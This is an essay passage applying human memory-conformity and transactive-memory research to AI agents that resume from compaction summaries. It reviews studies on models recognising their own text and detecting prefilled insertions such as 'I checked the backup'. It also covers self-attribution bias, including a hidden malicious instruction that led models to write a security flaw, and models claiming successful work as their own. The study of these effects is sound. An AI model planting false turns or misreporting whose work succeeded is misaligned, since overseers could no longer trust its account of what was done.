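In the experiments so far, the false record was usually presented as the person's own. In *Memory conformity*, Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003) tested what happens when the information openly comes from someone else. The two people in each pair watched different videos of the same crime, each showing details that the other did not. Some pairs then discussed the crime before each person recalled it alone. Of the witnesses who had talked, 71 per cent recalled something they could only have learned from their partner. Adults in their sixties and seventies were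 no more susceptible than those under 30.

Each partner in this experiment really had seen the items they mentioned, so their reports were correct. The hearer was wrong to claim to have seen them too. An agent that writes "I ran the migration test" after reading a colleague's correct report makes the same kind of mistake.

Other experiments, on what psychologists call the social contagion of memory, have the partner introduce false items deliberately. A participant and an actor posing as another participant look at pictures of household scenes, such as a kitchen. They take turns recalling the objects, and the actor names a few that were not there. When participants later recall the scenes alone, they include some of these false objects. They do so more often if they saw each scene for 15 seconds instead of 60, and if the object fits the scene well, as a toaster fits a kitchen better than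 oven mitts do. Similarly, a plausible false line in a summary, such as "The migration test passed", is more dangerous than a strange one because most readers would expect to find it there.

*When Eyewitnesses Talk*, by Wright, Memon and colleagues, distinguishes three reasons why people may repeat another witness's error. They may go along out of politeness, believe that the other person is right, or form a false memory of their own. People also conform when they answer in private, where politeness is a less likely explanation. In a later study, Gabbert and colleagues asked people to circle the items they remembered only from the conversation. People circled about half of the wrong items and thought they had seen the other half themselves.

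People trust a partner's account more when the partner seems to know more. In the same later study, the experimenters told some people that they had seen a scene for half as long as their partner, and others that they had seen it for twice as long. The first group deferred more. People can also be swayed by a more confident witness. Three employees were present when Timothy McVeigh rented the truck he used in the Oklahoma City bombing. Two of them at first thought he had come alone, but they changed their minds after talking to the third, who was more confident and described an accomplice. The FBI now thinks the supposed accomplice was an innocent customer who rented a truck the next day.

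By these standards, a resumed agent should be highly suggestible. It has not seen the test log since the compaction, while the summarizer saw all of it, and summaries usually state their contents without any sign of doubt. Deferring to a source that saw more is often right, but it becomes a problem when the summary sounds more confident than its evidence justifies.

High stakes can make people less independent. Wright and colleagues describe an experiment by Baron, Vandello and Brunsman in which people identified a culprit after hearing an actor give a wrong answer. Telling people that police and courts would use the results made them less likely to follow the actor when the task was easy, but more likely when it was hard, apparently because they wanted to be right and did not trust their own memory. An agent about to release a fix to live customers may be in a similar position to the people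 given the hard task. Telling it that the release is important might make it rely more on the summary, unless it also has a way to check.

*Memory conformity: disentangling the steps toward influence during a discussion* analysed recordings of pairs who had seen slightly different scenes. The person who started the discussion was more likely to influence the other. People were also more open to a new item than to one that left out or contradicted something they had seen. A compaction summary has both advantages, because the agent reads it before doing anything else and almost everything in it is new to an agent that has lost its history.

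Several witnesses who repeat the same error are not necessarily more persuasive than one witness who repeats it. Foster and colleagues gave people three police reports about a theft. The reports contained the same error once or three times and were attributed to either one witness or three. The title of a later paper gives the result of its new experiments and its review of earlier ones: *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase eyewitness suggestibility independently of repetition of misinformation*. Repeated compactions could repeat an error in a similar way. If the tenth summary, a progress file and a message to Dana all state that the test passed, the agent may treat them as three confirmations even though they all derive from one line.

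Warnings have had mixed results. In *Explorations in the social contagion of memory* (2002), Meade and Roediger found that the effect persisted even when they warned people that the partner's answers might create false memories. In *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* (2026), Smołka and Rubínová showed 309 people four videos of similar surveillance missions and then gave them false information about what they had seen. A warning given afterwards made people less likely to accept the false items on a recognition test. Some of those items came from one of the other three missions, an error that an agent could easily make after running four similar migrations in one day. A warning helps people because it prompts them to check a memory that may still be intact. An agent with only the summary would have no such memory to check and could do little more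 than lower its confidence in every line.

### Couples who divide the remembering

Other people are also a source of accurate information. Many couples rely on each other this way, and one partner may remember birthdays while the other remembers where the passports are. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this transactive memory, a shared system in which each person stores some of the information and knows what the others store.

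Wegner, Raymond and Erber (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, tested this with 59 couples who had been dating for at least three months. Some people worked with their own partner and others with a stranger from another couple. Each pair studied 64 sentences in silence, each with an underlined item to remember from one of seven topics, such as food, history or television. Wegner and colleagues told some pairs which person should remember which topics, and left the other pairs to themselves. Afterwards everyone wrote down what they remembered, alone. A pair scored a point for each item that either of them recalled, with these averages:

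| Pair | No topics assigned | Topics assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Dating couples | 31.4 | 23.8 |
| Strangers | 27.6 | 30.1 |

Without the assignment, the couples did better than the strangers and agreed more about which of them knew more about each topic. The assignment made the couples do much worse than the strangers, presumably because it conflicted with the division they already had. This harm was clearer than the couples' initial advantage, which was modest and which Wegner and colleagues call "not particularly robust".

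These couples never talked while remembering. When people do recall things together, the result is often worse than one would expect. Suppose one person working alone would recall the set of items $A$ and another the set $B$. Pooling their separate lists gives

$$|A \cup B| = |A| + |B| - |A \cap B|.$$

If two people working separately each recall ten items and have four in common, their pooled list contains 16. Two strangers who recall together typically produce fewer, perhaps 13 in this example. Psychologists call this shortfall from the pooled list collaborative inhibition. The pair may still recall more than either person would alone. A common explanation for the shortfall is that people search their memories in their own order and lose their place when they hear someone else's items.

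Couples do not always suffer this loss. Harris, Barnier and colleagues (2019), in *Features of successful and unsuccessful collaborative memory conversations in long-married couples*, note that some couples remember more by talking together, which psychologists call collaborative facilitation, while others remember less. They therefore examined whether the way couples communicated explained the difference. Decades of marriage evidently don't guarantee a benefit, so closeness alone cannot make one person's words work as part of another's memory.

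### Cues that revive a memory and cues that replace it

*Transactive memory in small intimate groups* discusses research that treats couples as socially distributed cognitive systems, meaning that partners do some of their remembering jointly. Clark and Chalmers similarly allowed that a trusted collaborator might hold some of a person's beliefs. A more cautious claim is that remembering together lies between memory and testimony, because a partner's words can function as part of a person's remembering or as testimony.

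Suppose a retired couple are trying to recall a restaurant from their honeymoon. The husband says "it had a blue door", and his wife remembers the door, the street and the name, Da Marco. She is remembering with help, because his remark caused her to remember, but her reason for believing the name was Da Marco is her own experience of the place. She could keep that belief even if she learned that he had been guessing about the door.

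In another version, he says "it was called Da Marco" and she takes his word for it, but it brings back no memory. If she learned that he was guessing, she should give up the belief. His statement is testimony, even though it is about something she was there for.

The social contagion experiments add a troublesome third version, in which she accepts the name from him and then seems to remember seeing it above the door. Her belief feels like memory to her, although it rests on his word. She might even defend it after learning that he had guessed. In a real conversation, all this may happen within a minute, and they may both be unable to tell which details came from whom.

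A preservationist would say that in the first version her original warrant survived the years when she could not recall the name. On Barnett's account, she believes it for her own reasons in the first version and because of his statement in the second. On both views, the difference depends on what her belief is now based on, which she cannot always discover by introspection. Someone could test for it as the altered-statement studies do. She still has some memory of her own if she would have objected had he said "Da Mario", but she is relying on him if she would have accepted any Italian name.

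Researchers disagree about how much a good cue can recover. Lindsay and Read (2020) argue that people lack effective cues for vast portions of their past, and that a sufficiently distinctive cue can sometimes bring back events they had long forgotten. In the late 1990s, Lindsay, Read and two colleagues recruited people who had kept diaries years earlier and chose an old year from each person's diary, preferably one the person had not reread. A diary entry may bring back the day it describes, or it may be merely informative, like the entry about Professor Plum that Barnett's detective found in his diary.

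### What an agent can have once its history is gone

An agent that has lost its history and kept only the summary cannot remember in the first way, because its weights hold no trace of the test that the summary could revive. The agent can accept the line about the test as the wife accepts her husband's word. It can also do something like the third version, if it generates details that the summary never gave and treats them as recollections. For example, if asked how long the test took, it might answer "about twenty minutes" because migration tests often take that long.

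The agent can detect some false lines in a summary. It can notice that two lines contradict each other, that a file the summary mentions doesn't exist, or that a claim is implausible given what it knows about databases. Its $d$ in the formula for reviews is therefore above zero for some errors, but it is close to zero for a plausible error that the files can't reveal, such as "passed" for "failed" when the test changed nothing. People who read their own altered statements a month later in Sagana's third experiment did better than that, catching 37 per cent of the changes without a hint.

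This limits what one can conclude from Cochran's comparison. The students may have resisted changes to their "own" answers because they still remembered the slideshow and what they had said about it. The label "yours" gave them a reason to use that memory. A resumed agent that reads "you wrote this summary" has no such memory, so the label could increase its trust in the summary without helping it catch errors. Whether models respond to such labels and whether they notice text that someone else has inserted into their own turns are separate questions.

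If the agent can search a copy of the raw log, the summary can work as a cue. "Dana approved the release" can lead the agent to search for Dana's message and read "once the backup is done". This is still rereading, but it resembles the wife's recovery of the name in the way that matters for trust. The agent's belief is now based on the message, so the agent could keep that belief after learning that the summarizer was careless.

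An agent with a complete log still needs a reason to search it. Without one, the log can be as inaccessible in practice as a memory that nothing prompts. "Dana approved the release" sounds settled, so it gives the agent little reason to look further. "Dana replied about the release at 14:10, with a condition" is hardly longer and would almost certainly lead the agent to check the log. An outside summarizer can write the second line as well as the agent can. For an agent with a log, a summary may therefore be more useful if it contains distinctive names, times and file locations than if it tries to state every conclusion in full.

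### Two instances and one summary

Two instances resemble Gabbert's witnesses when one edits the payment code and the other runs the migration test and writes a summary for both, because each has seen part of the event. When the editing instance later reads "the test passed" alongside "the payment code now checks for duplicates," it may take both for its own observations. Human witnesses make this mistake even though they still remember their own video. After a compaction, the editing instance no longer remembers its own part, so it can identify what it did only from the summary's wording or a label.

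Wegner and colleagues explain transactive memory by comparing it to two ways computers share information. Some computers read from and write to a common store, while others keep separate stores, each with a short directory of what the others contain. People have to use directories because nobody can connect two brains, but instances of an AI agent can do either. If one instance edits and another tests in the same workspace, the editing instance can open the test log itself instead of relying on the testing instance's account. If they have separate histories, the editing instance needs a directory entry such as "the testing instance ran the migration; ask it about failures".

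People start their directories from stereotypes, then refine them by making explicit agreements, learning each other's strengths and noticing who had access to what. Two instances with the same weights have the same general knowledge, so an accurate directory for them mainly records access, such as which of them saw the log. An instance can easily lose its directory, because the directory sits in the same context that compaction shortens, while a couple carry theirs in their heads. If the summary drops the entry, the editing instance may repeat the test or, worse, assume that the other one has checked the backup when neither has. Couples in Wegner's experiment may have been similarly confused when a new assignment of topics conflicted with their old one.

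When the testing instance still has its full history, the editing instance can ask it how large the sample was and get an answer from the log. This is still testimony, but it comes from a witness who knows the facts and can answer questions. An agent that resumes from its own summary cannot question its earlier self this way, so a colleague with an intact history may be a better source about the test than the agent's own note. If compaction has shortened both histories, each instance can only quote the summary to the other. Their agreement then adds no evidence, because both rely on the same summary. Wright and colleagues likewise say that police should ask witnesses whether they have talked to each other and should not treat those who have as independent.

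Developers could have each instance summarize its own part before it sees the other's draft, then combine the two summaries and keep a label on every line. Collaborative inhibition suggests this precaution, although its usual cause may not apply. People lose items because a partner interrupts their search through memory, whereas an instance writing a summary has the text in front of it. But an instance that reads its partner's draft first might adopt the partner's view of what was important, as human witnesses tend to follow whoever speaks first. The combined summary would be longer, and someone would have to resolve any contradictions. If the editing instance wrote "release needs a backup" and the testing instance wrote "ready to release", the disagreement would at least be visible, and whichever instance resumed could ask Dana.

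## Experiments on whether models recognise their own past text

Cochran's students could compare an altered answer with what they remembered of the slideshow. A language model trying to tell its own words from someone else's has only the text in its context and what it computes from that text. When the payment agent writes a summary, it has to identify which turns of the history were its own. When it reads a summary, it may trust the text more if it takes it for its own work. Researchers have tested models on both points, mostly with short texts rather than compacted histories.

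### How predictable a model finds its own text

A language model writes by giving each possible next token a probability and then picking one. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is at that moment:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$, and entropy is measured in nats. Suppose the text so far is "The migration test" and the only possible next tokens are "passed" and "failed". If the model gives each a probability of 50 per cent, the entropy is 0.69 nats. If it gives "passed" 95 per cent, the entropy is 0.20 nats, about 3.5 times lower. An entropy of zero means the model gives one token a probability of 100 per cent.

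*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that models trained for conversation have three to four times lower entropy on their own text than on other text. Part of the difference comes from the chat format, because these models are more certain in the assistant's turn than in the user's. To isolate the effect of authorship, five models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all the answers. Each model was least uncertain on its own answers. If one model's answers had simply been easy to predict, all five models would have been least uncertain on those.

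The effect depends on a model's size and training. It was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed almost no effect before its conversational training. G. and Lindsey also tested OLMo 3 at successive stages of training. After the model had learned to imitate example answers, its own text lowered its entropy only when that text appeared in the assistant's turn. Later training on people's preferences between answers extended the effect to its own text anywhere in the context.

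A model could show all this without any notion of itself. G. and Lindsey found that the model internally represents how surprising the latest token was, and that artificially raising this signal raised its output entropy. A model's own text seldom contains tokens to which it assigns low probability, so its output entropy stays low.

A model can also have low entropy on a text without claiming to have written it. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) notes that the Llama model has very low entropy on famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence, but denies having written them when asked.

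### Asking a model whether it wrote something

Some earlier studies that asked models directly found that they recognise their own text well, while others found that they barely beat chance. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, trace much of the disagreement to how researchers set up the test. They had 21 models respond to 250 prompts, including requests to summarise how-to articles. A model then had to either pick its own response from a pair that included another model's, or say whether it had written a single response shown alone.

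Models distinguished their own texts from those of an equally able model with an average accuracy of about 60 per cent when shown pairs and 52 to 54 per cent when shown single texts, where guessing would give 50. Some models did much better with pairs. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, reached 79 per cent when the texts appeared in its own turns, but only 54 per cent with single texts. A resumed agent faces the harder task because it has one summary and nothing to compare it with.

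The models also tended to claim the better text as their own. They nearly always recognised their own text when the other came from a much weaker model, but did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one. Differences in ability, measured by people's votes on a public leaderboard, explained between a quarter and a third of the variation in each model's accuracy. If a stronger model summarises the payment agent's history, the agent may therefore be more likely to take that summary for its own than a mediocre one it wrote itself.

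G. obtained far better results with single texts. When shown one-sentence summaries of news articles, the Llama model gave a probability of 85 to 88 per cent that it had written its own summaries, and close to zero that it had written those by people. In the tests by St. Amand and colleagues, the same model scored barely above chance on single texts, probably because they compared it with other models, whose writing is much more like its own. Llama also gave about as high a probability to summaries from the version of itself that had not had conversational training. It seems to recognise a way of writing that it could have produced, rather than the specific texts it did produce.

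G. then told the model to write summaries as 22 different characters. Asked in its ordinary role as an assistant, the model claimed to have written 89 per cent of the librarian's summaries and 5 per cent of the pirate's, although the same weights had produced both. When the model judged in character, it claimed 97 per cent of the dragon's summaries as the pirate, but 30 per cent of the pirate's as the dragon.

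For characters far from the ordinary assistant, the best predictor of whether character $e$ would claim a text was

$$H_{\text{assistant}}(\text{text}) - H_e(\text{text}),$$

the amount by which the text is easier to predict for the character than for the assistant. G. tried 22 other characters in place of the assistant, and none worked as well overall. He suggests that the model judges authorship by comparing two hypotheses, with the ordinary assistant as the standard alternative. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model.

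Compaction prompts often call for a style different from the model's usual one. The prompt Salle and colleagues used describes the model as a summarizer, and others call for terse lists under fixed headings. The payment agent might fail to recognise a summary it wrote in such a style, and might claim as its own a summary that another model wrote in the voice of an ordinary assistant.

### Words inserted into a model's turn

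A model receives a conversation as one long text, with labels that mark whose turn each part is. Developers can put words the model never wrote under the assistant's label, a practice called prefilling. Someone could insert "I checked the backup" into the payment agent's history this way, and the agent would receive it as one of its own turns.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice text falsely presented as their own. They asked models about harmless preferences, such as whether they preferred independent or blockbuster games, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings. Then they inserted text that argued for the other option, placing it in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier turn. Afterwards they asked the model whether anyone had tampered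 with its side of the conversation.

Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9 and 35 per cent of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged untouched text. It is therefore reliable when it flags a turn as not its own, but much less so when it accepts a turn as its own. If half the turns in a history were insertions, the formula for reviews implies that between 39 and 48 per cent of the turns it accepted would still be insertions. It detected insertions least often when they were complete earlier turns, which are the closest to a finished summary.

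These rates depend heavily on the question. When Wang and colleagues let Opus 4.5 reason before answering, it caught about 95 per cent of the insertions in its reasoning. These were easy to catch because the inserted reasoning had a visible marker that the model rarely uses for casual questions, and the model usually mentioned the odd structure. When judging complete earlier turns, it mostly cited an unfamiliar voice or a contradiction with its later answer.

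To separate style from content, Wang and colleagues had other models reword the insertions without changing the argument. Rewording multiplied the odds that Opus 4.5 would flag an insertion by 4.7, while arguing against the model's preference multiplied them by only 1.7. Arguing against its preference did, however, multiply the odds that the model would go back to its usual answer by 32, while rewording had little effect on this. The 32-fold increase is partly a product of the design, since a model is unlikely to abandon an argument for the option it already prefers.

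Opus 4.5 often returned to its usual answer without reporting any tampering, including in 28 per cent of cases with complete earlier turns. People in the experiment by Stille and colleagues similarly corrected most of the altered answers, although few suspected that anyone had changed them. But a model can return to its usual answer only when it has a preference. The payment agent has no standing opinion about whether the backup finished, so it would have no such reason to reject a false line saying that it did.

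Models relied on even less dependable cues in long transcripts of coding work. GPT-5.2 and some Gemini models claimed successful work as their own more readily than failed work. An agent with this habit would be more likely to claim "the migration test passed" than "the migration test failed", regardless of who ran the test. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, disowned nearly all the work, including most of its own successes. In another test, the software had left hidden formatting tags in some messages, and Opus 4.5 treated the tags as a sign that the messages were not its own.

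Models also rarely mention an insertion unless asked. Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant turn in ordinary conversations, and Opus 4.6 gave a replaced turn a higher probability of tampering than an original one about 80 per cent of the time. But when the researchers only asked models to continue the conversation, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were the only ones that ever remarked on the replaced turn, and they seldom did. A developer who wants the payment agent to catch "I checked the backup" would have to ask it to check for insertions.

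### Checking words against an earlier intention

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models to read a sentence and say the first word that came to mind. He then forced the answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 normally called it an accident.

Next, he recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with the concept of bread and added it to the model's activity while it was reading the sentence, before the forced answer. The model then accepted the word as intended more often. It also invented a reason why bread had come to mind, much as people in the choice blindness experiments explained choices they had not made. Adding an unrelated concept, or adding bread after the forced answer, did not have this effect. Lindsey concludes that the model consults its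 earlier internal states to decide whether it meant what it said. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1, but he stresses that such abilities are very unreliable.

G. and Lindsey found something similar in Llama. They asked it to think of a food, started its answer with "Haggis is", and then asked whether someone had written that opening for it. It usually answered yes. When they replaced the stored computations for the original question with those from a question explicitly about haggis, the model stopped reporting an insertion, even if they made the replacement just before it gave its verdict. The part of the replacement that changed the verdict lay outside the internal signals for surprise and entropy. So Llama's explicit reports of authorship use a different mechanism from the one that makes it more certain when it reads its own text.

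A model's internal states normally depend only on its weights and the text it has processed. If Opus 4.1 had picked "bread" itself by an unlikely random draw, its states would have been exactly the same as when Lindsey inserted the word. The check can therefore show what the model was likely to say at that point, but not what it did say. So I think it goes too far to describe the model as remembering what it meant to say, which would come close to Burge's condition that memory marks a step as the reasoner's own.

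For the same reason, a separate call with the same weights and conversation could judge the payment agent's turns as well as the acting instance could, since both would compute the same states. A different model could not judge them as well, because its states would reflect what that model would have said.

### Whether models trust text more when it is their own

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, ran an experiment on models that resembles Cochran's. Eight models judged moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. Wang and Koch then planted an answer that the model had not favoured and described it as the model's own previous answer, the user's or another AI's. For the three older models with the largest differences, the planted answer overtook the model's original choice in these shares of cases:

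| Model | Labelled as its own | Labelled as the user's | Labelled as another AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 100% | 100% | 61% |

The wording had less effect on the other five models, most of them newer. The gap between "your own" and "another AI's" ranged from 5 points in GPT-5.4 to 27 in Qwen-3.7-Max. When Wang and Koch varied the phrasing, most of the effect came from the word "your".

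Cochran's students, by contrast, resisted the altered answers slightly more when they thought the answers were their own, perhaps because they remembered what they had said. The models could not see their original judgement, so the label "your previous answer" gave them a reason to agree, and they had nothing to check it against. A resumed agent that reads "you wrote this summary" is in the same position. But the dilemmas have no correct answers, so sticking to an earlier opinion is less clearly a mistake than believing a false test result.

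Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, used questions with correct answers, asking models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They later asked again, often with advice supposedly from another model, and either showed or hid the first answer. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent when it was shown. The effect did not appear when the researchers presented the first answer as another model's.

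Some of this consistency was unjustified. When there was no advice and the first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence was almost exactly right on average. Showing the answer made it overconfident by 21 percentage points, although the answer told it nothing new about the city. But when the researchers asked which of two numbers is even and showed Gemma a wrong answer as its own, it changed the answer about three-quarters of the time, so it was not just copying. Gemma could check that answer by looking at the numbers, whereas the payment agent cannot check "the test passed" by looking at the log after a compaction.

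Where a text appears in the conversation can affect a model's judgement of it more than being told who wrote it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code changes and other actions for correctness or risk. Telling a model that it had written the code usually moved the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Putting the same code in the model's own earlier turn, instead of the user's, made the ratings noticeably more favourable. In one setting, where a hidden malicious instruction had led models to write a security flaw, this placement made them five times as likely to approve the code.

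The bias was strongest when the model had produced the action itself, and it was often weak or absent when another model had. It also did the most harm when the work was bad. In one test, a model shown code in a fresh context rated a working change above a broken one 99 per cent of the time. When the model rated its own code in the same conversation where it had written it, the figure fell to about 90 per cent, mainly because it gave the broken changes higher ratings. Giving models more room to reason did not reliably reduce the bias.

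Khullar and colleagues found that stated authorship matters little, while Wang and Koch found that the word "your" matters a good deal, at least in older models. The difference may be due to the tasks. A model can inspect code, but it may have no reason to favour a planted moral opinion except that it supposedly held that opinion before. Most lines in a summary are more like the opinion, because the agent cannot inspect what they describe. But GPT-5.4's small gap suggests that newer models may give such labels little weight in either kind of task.

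A model's belief about which text is its own can also affect its judgments more than actual authorship does. St. Amand and colleagues trained three models to recognise their own text and then had them rank answers from several models. After the training most similar to the ranking task, two of the three ranked their own answers higher, while the smallest mostly ranked its own lower. The researchers also trained one OpenAI model to claim a Qwen model's text as its own, and it then ranked Qwen's answers more than one place higher. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that cues about a model's identity can also shift its preference for itself. An agent could therefore give another model's summary the extra trust it gives its own work if it believed it had written the summary.

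### What remains after a compaction

After a compaction, the model's internal states come from the summary instead of the original text. They can reflect what the summary says about the agent's intentions, but the agent can no longer compare a line with what it was about to say at that point in the work. Lindsey's check and the one that G. and Lindsey found in Llama both require the text that came before the words in question. To judge who wrote the summary, the agent has to rely on the text's style and content and any labels the software provides.

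Entropy may still give a model a faint clue that it wrote a text, since the model computes entropy as it reads. But much of the text's predictability comes from the context in which the model wrote it. With the log in view, "48 passed, 0 failed" is almost the only way to finish the line. Without the log, the model can't predict the numbers, so an exact result that an agent copied itself may be less predictable to it than a vague "the tests went well" from another model. G. and Lindsey did not test histories that mix a model's own text with tool results, as an agent's history does.

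Even perfect recognition of style would identify the model and not the instance. Let $A$ be the hypothesis that the acting instance wrote summary $s$, and $C$ the hypothesis that a separate call to the same model wrote it from the same history and instruction. Both draw their words from the same probabilities, so

$$\frac{P(s \mid A)}{P(s \mid C)} = 1.$$

Reading the summary therefore gives the agent no evidence about which of the two wrote it. The agent could learn that only from a record kept by the software.

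The best time to catch an inserted turn is before compaction, while the original conversation still exists. Suppose someone has inserted "I checked the backup" into the payment agent's history. The agent might notice, if asked to look for tampering, that the sentence doesn't sound like its own. If it misses the insertion, it may restate the claim in its summary as "Backup checked and complete". The agent that resumes will then read the false claim in its own usual style, without the unfamiliar wording that was the best clue to its origin.

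## Experiments that change who writes the summary

A model's ability to recognise its own writing matters for compaction only if the author of a summary affects what the agent does next. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does by keeping one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as the agent and changing only the model that summarised its history. The agent worked on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to check fixes for real bugs in open-source software.

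| Summarizer | Tasks solved | Summaries per task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 55.5% | 1.01 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, the agent's own model | 50.5% | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49.0% | 1.13 |

The agent did best with another model's summaries, but the scores come from a random sample of 200 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The standard error of the middle score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.505 \times 0.495}{200}} \approx 0.035,$$

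or 3.5 percentage points. For the difference between two such scores it is about 5 points, so Qwen3.5-27B's lead is only about one standard error, and the gap between the other two is much less. All three summarizers faced the same tasks, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise than this. Still, the lead amounts to ten tasks and the smaller gap to three. The experiment gives some evidence against a large advantage for the agent's own model, but it can't rank the three summarizers.

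The test was also mild, because the agent needed only about one summary per task and the software kept the last two turns word for word. The prompt asked every summarizer, including GLM-4.7-Flash, to write for "the next model", so the experiment didn't test notes that a model addressed to itself.

Li and colleagues then trained the agent to act and summarize together, rewarding both when it solved the task. This raised its score from 50.5 to 56.0 per cent, about what the untrained agent achieved with Qwen3.5-27B's summaries. When they trained it on compacted histories but not on writing the summaries, it reached 54.5 per cent, so most of the gain came from learning to work from a summary. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, full training raised the score from 13.5 to 20.2 per cent, while training without summary-writing left it at 12.4. Li and colleagues did not train an outside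 summarizer for the same agent, so these gains don't show that the agent should write its own summaries.

Salle and colleagues made a similar swap on PaperBench, where agents reimplement machine-learning papers. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about as well with summaries by the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 as with its own. With Haiku's summaries, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell from 0.38 to 0.18. Salle and colleagues suggest that Haiku's summaries may suit Opus because both models come from Anthropic. Another possible explanation for the OpenAI models' lower scores is that Haiku could not read their private reasoning. GPT-5.4's score fell just as much when it summarized its own work without that reasoning, but GPT-5.3-Codex's did not fall, so missing reasoning cannot explain both drops. The experiment used only three papers, with two runs of each per setting.

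### Handing a task to another model

In a handoff, a second model takes over the work. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) interrupted coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and passed their tasks between a cheap model and a stronger one from the same company. Along with the edited files, the incoming model received either the full history, a summary by the outgoing model, a summary it wrote itself from the full history, or no account of the earlier work. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over seven points of interruption.

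| Handoff | Full history | Outgoing model's summary | Incoming model's summary | Files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 69.2 | 71.8 | 69.6 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol | 67.5 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 79.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 65.6 | 66.8 | 63.7 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna | 81.0 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 75.4 |

The outgoing model, which did the work, is the weaker of the pair in the first two rows and the stronger in the last two, so averaging all four rows roughly cancels differences in skill. On that average, the outgoing model's summaries led to 1.2 points more success than the incoming model's. The stronger model's summaries, averaged the same way, led to only 0.1 points more success than the weaker model's. Both differences are small, and the first comes almost entirely from the Claude models.

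These results don't quite match the payment agent's case, because no model both did the work and continued from its own summary. The outgoing model did the work, and the incoming model would resume it without firsthand knowledge of it.

The largest effect is in the last column. Sol solved 79.7 per cent of the tasks when it inherited only Luna's files, but 68.8 per cent with a summary of Luna's work, whichever model wrote it. A weaker model's wrong turns seem to hinder a stronger successor even when the successor writes the summary itself. When cheap models took over from a stronger one, they did worse without an account of what it had done. If a stronger model took over the payment repair, it might do better with only the code, although it could not learn from the files what Dana had approved.

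Other handoff experiments find that the successor matters. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) compares successors that received summary notes with successors that received only the code. The notes cut steps by 30 to 46 per cent but raised the share of solved tasks by only 1.7 to 9.4 percentage points, and no form of handoff was best for every successor. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tests six models on 1,039 takeover tasks. A structured record of the earlier work helped all six find relevant evidence and helped most of them continue the task. *AgentBaton* (2026) suggests that timing matters too, because a cheaper model can take over more successfully once a working draft and test results exist.

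### Changing the agent and shortening the record

These experiments usually both change the agent and shorten its history. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, separated these changes using 56 small games whose rules the player must discover. In one game, lamps show how to set two dials. Pressing one button starts an operation, and the player's life ends unless they complete it correctly within three moves. The rules of each game fit into 300 characters, and an agent given them nearly always wins.

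Liu compared a single agent that played eight lives and kept its whole history with a chain of eight agents that each played one life and left the next a note of up to 300 characters. All six models tested learned less in the chain. After eight agents, the chain had reached about the level that the single agent reached after four lives.

The loss arose mainly because each note drew only on the previous note and one new life. Changing the agent did not cause it, since each new agent did as well as the single agent when given the complete record of earlier lives. This is what one would expect if an instance's only access to its past is the text in its context. In a third version, the writer could consult the record of every earlier life, although the next player still received only 300 characters. This recovered 70 to 82 per cent of the loss on the games with the largest losses. For one model,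 the share of a game's rules that the notes contained rose from 24 to 47 per cent.

Most of that record described lives the writer had not played, so access to the evidence helped more than playing one life and reading a predecessor's note. Likewise, by the payment agent's tenth compaction, a summarizer with the saved logs might write a better summary than the agent could from its ninth summary. Telling writers to record evidence or keep a structured ledger changed little in Liu's games.

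### Entries that the summarizer adds

In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) studied what summarizers add to a history. They used GPT-5.6 Luna as both the agent and the summarizer, in separate calls, on tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps for messages, notes and payments. They split the summaries into 26,881 entries and used another model to check whether each entry had a source in a tool result or the previous summary.

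| Section of the summary | Entries without a source |
|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 86.1% |
| All entries | 17.9% |

Among entries that annotators checked, those without a source were correct almost as often (90.6 per cent) as those with one (92.2 per cent). The user's instruction did not count as a source because it stayed in the agent's context anyway, so an entry that only restated it could count as unsupported. The checking model also missed some sources, so the percentages of unsupported entries are upper bounds.

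Summarizers are told to write much of this material. Of the 29 compaction prompts that Min and Chen collected from agent systems, 21 include a request for decisions or next steps. Only about a fifth of the unsupported decisions and to-dos in one summary reappeared in the next, yet each summary contained about four, so most were new. In effect, the summarizer plans the task again at each compaction, so a line such as "Next: release the fix" may not reflect any decision the agent made.

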